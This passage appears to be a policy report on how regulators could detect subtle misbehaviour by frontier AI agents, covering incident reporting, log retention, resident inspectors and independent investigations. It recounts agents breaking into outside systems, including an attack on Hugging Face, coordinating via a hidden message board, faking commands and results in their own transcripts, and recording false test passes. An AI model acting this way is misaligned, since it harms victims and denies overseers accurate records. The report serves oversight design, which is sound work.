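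Access widened again soon afterwards. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. In November METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

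The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Evaluators with the best access may therefore be able to publish only the smallest share of what they saw. A regulator could avoid this if it had the right to read the full version in confidence and staff who understood it.

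### What governments can test themselves

If five developers each released a major model every three months, and a government team of four spent ten business days on each, the 20 tests a year would take 160 person-weeks, or about three and a half full-time jobs. Even a small regulator could staff that. But after testing Mythos 5, METR wrote that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer. If ten people spent eight weeks on each model, the work would need about 35 full-time staff, which is most of the EU AI Office's safety unit.

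Tests before release would also miss models that a developer uses only inside the company. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies volunteered, and a regulator that relies on volunteers will learn least about the developers that refuse.

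Testing can be dangerous too. After Mythos 5 acted against real people during its hacking test, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the institute made before resuming most testing around the start of October: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. Britain's national cybersecurity agency helped. A regulator without such help could cause the kind of incident it was trying to prevent. If it stops testing while it improves its security, it will have no test results for models released in the meantime.

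Governments can build their testing skills without a developer's permission. Stein and colleagues suggest that evaluators develop their methods on models with publicly available weights and then apply them to closed ones. A government team could plant a flaw in an open-weight model, as Marks and colleagues did, and see whether its own staff find it. The exercise would show how well the team can find flaws when it has full access to a model. To do the same with a closed frontier model, the team would still need the developer's weights, training data and logs.

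## What a regulator would need to detect subtle misbehaviour

American state laws on frontier AI give regulators no routine way to get a developer's logs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, describes the law's intended approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks that evidence. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to check, so it must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

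Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a research group's policy brief from September 2026:

- Make developers report near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.
- Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
- Specify which data developers must keep.
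- Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.
- Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Others have proposed regular disclosure about internal use, inspectors based at the company and more technical staff for the regulator.

These powers work much better together, as the invented example of the falsified software tests illustrates. Engineers noticed 10 of the 1,000 false passes and attributed five to the agent. Even if the developer reported all five and the regulator understood every report, the regulator would know about only five. If the developer reran a random 30% of the tests its agent recorded as passed, it would find about 300 false passes and could use its logs to confirm that the agent recorded them. With a duty to report and capable staff at the regulator, the regulator would understand all 300, compared with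 only 15 at the earlier rates of reporting and understanding.

### Near misses, tests and internal use

OpenAI had at least three near misses before its agents attacked Hugging Face, including the message board that its staff found on 27 June. If the law had required a report within three days, a regulator could have heard about the board by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began.

That assumes OpenAI would have recognised the board as a near miss, but the on-call staff had decided that the test didn't even have to stop. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a definition that leaves less to staff judgement. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that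 argument.

Suppose a developer claims that the agents in its hacking tests can't reach the internet or contact one another. The events OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would have contradicted this claim, whether or not anybody thought them dangerous. Ortega designed the system for models in public use, so a regulator would have to extend it to tests and internal use.

The method could also cover falsified tests. If a developer claims that at most one in 10,000 of its agent's recorded passes is false, and a check of 20,000 passes finds 12 false ones, the developer would have to report that result. Developers could avoid the rule by making very few claims, or vague ones, so the regulator would need the power to reject a case that left out whether agents report their work honestly.

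Definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that in 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and four years later it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A regulator could start with a short list of examples and revise it every year.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues against broad reporting duties in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It expects such duties to produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, and thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and the Forum credits this with concrete improvements in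 security. But so far the companies have shared this information with one another, so a regulator learns of a near miss only if a company separately decides to tell it.

The regulator also wouldn't have to read every report. Suppose five developers each have 2,000 near misses a month. They could send monthly totals by type, and the regulator could pick ten cases at random from each developer and ask for the full records. At four hours per case, the 50 cases would take 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. The regulator has to pick the cases, because a developer would be tempted to send its least embarrassing ones. Officials could still read every report of a rare or alarming type.

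### Safe harbours for early reports

A duty to report near misses requires developers to give the state evidence against themselves. A safe harbour reduces the penalty they face when they report, and adding a deadline can encourage them to report quickly. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. If a safe harbour had covered only reports made within three days of discovery, OpenAI would have had a reason to report the breach by 15 August.

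Developers also worry about private lawsuits, which a regulator's promise doesn't prevent. But shielding all the evidence would be unfair to victims. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) finds that people with sound claims often settle or lose because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models and company logs. A reasonable compromise would bar plaintiffs from using the incident report itself as evidence, but let a court order the company to produce the logs and emails that the report describes. Victims would then be no worse off than if the company had never reported.

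GovAI's proposal to pilot a safe harbour is sensible because nobody knows how much more developers would report under one. Counting reports wouldn't be enough to find out, since a rise might mean that agents had misbehaved more often. The regulator would also need its own random sample of near misses, to check what share of them developers had reported. If that share rose from 20% before the pilot to 60% during it, the safe harbour would probably be part of the reason.

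### Keeping the records

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents but don't say what evidence to keep. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, describe EU rules that require companies to keep logs for at least six months. The rules don't specify what a log must record about an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the work it hands to other agents.

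A six-month retention period for transcripts can also be too short. Anthropic found its model's January break-in more than six months after it happened, and only because it still had the transcripts. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare breach by searching old runs.

The records have to be detailed enough to show why an incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: the system, its surroundings, and the agent's reasoning. A false pass could belong to any of them. The developer may have rewarded false passes in training, someone may have left a misleading instruction in the code, or the agent may have misread an error message. To tell which, an investigator would need the training records, the files the agent read, the commands it ran, their output, and the agent's visible reasoning, as well as the old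 version of the code to rerun the test.

Agents can damage these records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, report that at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked commands or results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" as the result. The fakes they found were small experiments, and the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better ones. Many transcripts also had gaps, often because an agent's working environment had reset. Developers therefore need a system outside that environment to record what agents do.

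Storing the text of agents' runs is cheap. Five billion runs at one megabyte each would take up 5,000 terabytes and cost $25,000 a month to store, at an assumed monthly price of $5 per terabyte. Complete copies of the software and files that each agent worked with would cost far more, so a rule might require them only for a random sample of runs and for any run that triggered an alert.

Privacy is the more serious problem. Agents' logs contain customers' emails, code and medical questions, and a company that keeps the logs for years gives thieves more to steal. The regulator could let developers remove personal details from the logs of ordinary runs after a few months, but this might also remove evidence of a false pass.

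Preserved logs help detect misbehaviour only if someone searches them. For catching falsified tests, the most useful addition to a rule requiring developers to keep logs would be a requirement to rerun, each month, a random sample of the tests recorded as passed.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

The operator of an AI agent (the company or person running it) could make the agent identifiable by attaching a digital signature to everything it sends. A website could check the signature and know whom to contact. If the false tip sent to the Philadelphia police had carried a signature and their system had been able to check it, they could have seen at once that it came from an Anthropic model.

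An agent that has escaped its controls may not sign its traffic. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly through other companies' services, so any signature OpenAI added might have been lost on the way. Developers could also log all their agents' outgoing connections and answer victims' questions within a day.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If Hugging Face had that name when it announced the break-in on 16 July, a query about the server, answered within a day, could have identified the source by 17 July, three days before OpenAI did.

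Attributing actions to agents wouldn't have helped Services Australia, which hadn't noticed the Medicare breach. It would help a little with the falsified tests. Engineers noticed ten false passes but blamed five of them on ordinary bugs. A record linking each test result to an agent would let them attribute all ten correctly.

A website that can recognise an agent by its signature can also track or block the person who sent it. The signature could identify only the company operating the agent, which would keep the user's name private unless a court ordered its release.

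### Disclosure about internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify what they should disclose about that use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a list of disclosures covering any model that does important work inside the company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if the public can also use it. A developer would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

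The table gives some of their examples, with a possible use for each in the case of the falsified tests.

| Subject | What the developer would disclose | How it could help find false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones | Shows whether tests of a public model are relevant to the internal one |
| Usage | How long agents work unsupervised, and what share of changes to training code an expert reviews | Shows how much work nobody checks |
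| Safety measures | What monitoring the company has and how it tested it | Shows whether anyone compares recorded passes with real results |
| Governance | Who can use the models, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Tells the regulator whom to interview |

Suppose a developer discloses that its agents make 10,000 changes a month to its training code and that experts review 20% of them. The regulator then knows that 8,000 changes a month go unreviewed, and can ask someone to check a random sample of 300. Unlike incident reports, the disclosure also gives the total number of changes, which the regulator needs to calculate how often misbehaviour occurs.

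A regulator might have learned from this kind of disclosure that OpenAI's internal agents were doing research on the open internet with little supervision. That would have been a good reason to ask what else the agents had done there, though the disclosure itself probably wouldn't have revealed the Medicare breach.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the figures could reveal a company's plans. Competitors who saw a sudden increase in the share of computing power going to internal models, for example, could infer that a new project was under way and speed up their own. Details of monitoring could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. A developer would still risk embarrassment if officials disliked what they read, but the reporting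 is partly meant to create that risk.

Regular disclosure also suits the way developers now work. METR (2026) considers periodic risk assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at its release. An assessment at release would have missed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because that model was never going to be released.

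### Inspectors based at the company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the practice to a trial that began in 1974. The NRC adopted the practice in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors to plants the next year. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors. Each operating plant now has two, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Specialists from regional offices and headquarters support them.

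Placing two inspectors at each of five frontier developers would take only ten people, plus specialists to support them. The inspectors could attend incident meetings, read alerts, talk to engineers and choose logs to examine. In early July, OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about or understand the message board that other staff had found in June. An inspector who talked to both groups might have made the connection before the attack.

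Inspectors would also be the best way to detect subtle misbehaviour, because they could look for it before anyone at the company suspected anything. Every month, an inspector could pick 300 tests that were recorded as passed and have someone rerun them.

A nuclear inspector can walk around much of a reactor's equipment because it is in one place. An AI agent runs in a data centre that may be hundreds of miles from the engineers, so an account that can read the logs would be more useful to an AI inspector than a desk in their office. A developer can give outsiders this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

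The usual worry about resident inspectors is that they will come to see things the company's way. The NRC limits an inspector's posting at a plant to seven years. But in 2024 it began to allow repeat postings at the same plant, even without a break between them, while leaving the seven-year limit unchanged. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) called this guidance inconsistent. It had examined a complaint about an inspector who served at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its operator, and then, without breaking the NRC's policy, took a post at a neighbouring plant with the same operator.

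Companies can influence headquarters too. In August 2019, industry representatives met NRC managers privately and asked them to stop a series of experiments on a fire hazard. A manager stopped the experiments the same day. The representatives had reportedly objected to the test procedures, but the NRC later ran the experiments with essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000.

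Inspection programmes can also shrink. In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes to its inspections. Together with changes from 2025 and others still proposed, these cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC will do some inspections remotely and expects to document fewer findings of very low safety significance. It cites 25 years of safe operation and long-term improvement in plants' performance. AI developers have no such record, and a finding that looks minor, such as a few agents exchanging messages, may be the first sign of something serious.

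An AI regulator might find it harder than the NRC to stay independent of the industry, because so few people understand frontier models. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. A regulator could limit inspectors' postings to two years, ban them from owning shares in AI companies, and have a separate team repeat some of their checks. But an inspector on a short posting may need months of it to learn how a developer's systems work.

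### Investigations the company doesn't control

METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. It has already documented 44 incidents at four developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they invented results. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should establish what the agents did and why, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour.

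To detect subtle misbehaviour, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigation, the developer would also retrain the model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two originally planned. They started with about 285 transcripts and received a much fuller set only after pointing out gaps in the data. They couldn't run the model that led the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

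The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have this worry, because they wouldn't depend on invitations.

Ortega proposes giving a government agency this right, with access to the model and the relevant documents. The agency could then order every relevant developer to correct the weakness it found, which goes further than GovAI's recommendation to share lessons and check fixes. An investigation helps a regulator understand an incident but normally comes too late to reveal it, though it can uncover related incidents. If developers had been required to allow an investigation whenever someone took control of their internal systems, as happened at OpenAI by 5 July, investigators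 might have found the message board before the attack.

Finding the root cause is particularly valuable when misbehaviour is subtle. If investigators trace one false pass to a training exercise that rewarded the agent for it, they can search for other exercises with the same fault and estimate how widespread the behaviour is, without finding every false pass in customers' code.

The main costs are computing power and skilled people. The investigators at OpenAI spent about $400,000 of free credits in six days on having AI models analyse the records. At that rate, an investigation lasting 40 working days would cost about $2.7 million, and ten a year would cost $27 million, roughly half of the EU AI Office's budget. Regulators would have to reserve full investigations for a few cases or charge the developer for them.

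### Staff who can read the evidence

A worrying transcript can have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such behaviour, reviews ten cases where it did. For example, an agent may record a pass because the testing software timed out and reported success. The agent would not have tried to deceive anyone, so retraining it to be more honest would be wasted effort. To tell deception from a software fault, someone has to be able to rerun the test and read the code.

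The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was noticeably worse than a human researcher's. The analysis agents missed some cases of faked records, including one by the agent that had started the message board. A regulator will probably have to use AI agents for this work too, so it needs staff who can measure how much those agents miss.

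To estimate how many cases an AI reader misses, a regulator can hide known ones in the logs. Suppose officials add 50 false passes and the AI reader catches 40 of them, or 80%. If it also finds 120 real ones, the true number is probably about 150. The planted cases have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, or the estimate will be too low.

Maintaining expertise is hard even for an established regulator such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report* describes slow hiring that causes long vacancies at an agency where a third of employees can already retire. Responding to an Office of the Inspector General audit of the NRC's cybersecurity inspections, agency staff said that budget cuts for 2027 and 2028 would limit the training that outside experts could provide. An AI regulator would face the same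 problems while competing for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

### How channels can check one another

A regulator with two sources can compare them. If a victim reports a break-in that the developer never mentioned, the developer either missed it or chose not to report it. If an engineer describes an alert that is missing from the company's report, the regulator knows which record to request.

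With enough cases, the regulator can also estimate how many incidents both sources missed, using the ecologists' method for counting fish. If one list has A incidents, the other has B, and M appear on both, then

total ≈ (A × B) ÷ M

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other, but both sources usually find the conspicuous cases. In an invented example, a developer and its resident inspectors search separately for incidents, of which there are 200. Half are conspicuous, such as an agent reaching the internet, and half are quiet, such as a false pass. The developer and the inspectors each find 60% of the conspicuous incidents and 5% of the quiet ones.

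| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| On the developer's list | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| On the inspectors' list | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| On both lists, on average | 36 | 0.25 | 36.25 |

The formula gives a total of about 117 (65 × 65 ÷ 36.25), so the regulator would overlook most of the quiet incidents. Estimating each type separately doesn't solve the problem, because usually no quiet incident would be on both lists, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

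The formula can also overestimate the number of incidents, because whistleblowers tend to report what their company has left out. If a developer reports 40 incidents, whistleblowers report 10, and only one is on both lists, the formula gives 400, though the true number could be far lower.

Random inspection is the best solution. Suppose inspectors read a random 10% of the logs and recognise every incident in them. They would find about 20 of the 200 incidents, and about 6.5 of those would be on the developer's list of 65. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap (65 × 20 ÷ 6.5) gives the correct figure of 200, even though the developer still finds mostly conspicuous cases. But the inspectors have to recognise false passes, which usually means rerunning the tests.

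The lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. METR's 44 incidents at four developers and the 80 or more that OpenAI acknowledged to California don't meet this condition, so nobody can combine them to estimate a total.

### Trade secrets and security

A regulator that collected every developer's logs, training methods and security weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. It could avoid holding most of this material by having inspectors read it on the company's own systems and take away only their findings. OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises. They could reach detailed conclusions, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 extracts of the models' raw reasoning, to protect its intellectual property.

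This arrangement depends on inspectors seeing the real records through the developer's systems. If the company hid some of the logs, the regulator couldn't tell from its own files. The developer could give the regulator a daily code of the kind used in tamper-resistant logs. These codes would expose later changes while revealing almost nothing about the contents, but they couldn't show that the logs were complete when the codes were made.

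### Models with no developer watching

Most of these powers depend on the developer having logs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see what it does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

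Matias and Zhang would extend incident reporting to the whole supply chain. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could keep records of outgoing connections, and a hospital or bank that uses an agent could report the agent's failures. They also want the risk criteria to include an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, because a law based on the computing power used in training can miss a small model used for a dangerous task.

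A company that uses an open-weight agent to write software could also rerun a sample of the agent's recorded passes without needing the developer's permission. Regulators can study the model freely too. But someone who runs an agent at home to commit crimes won't keep logs for an inspector, so the regulator will have to rely on the victims to notice the harm.
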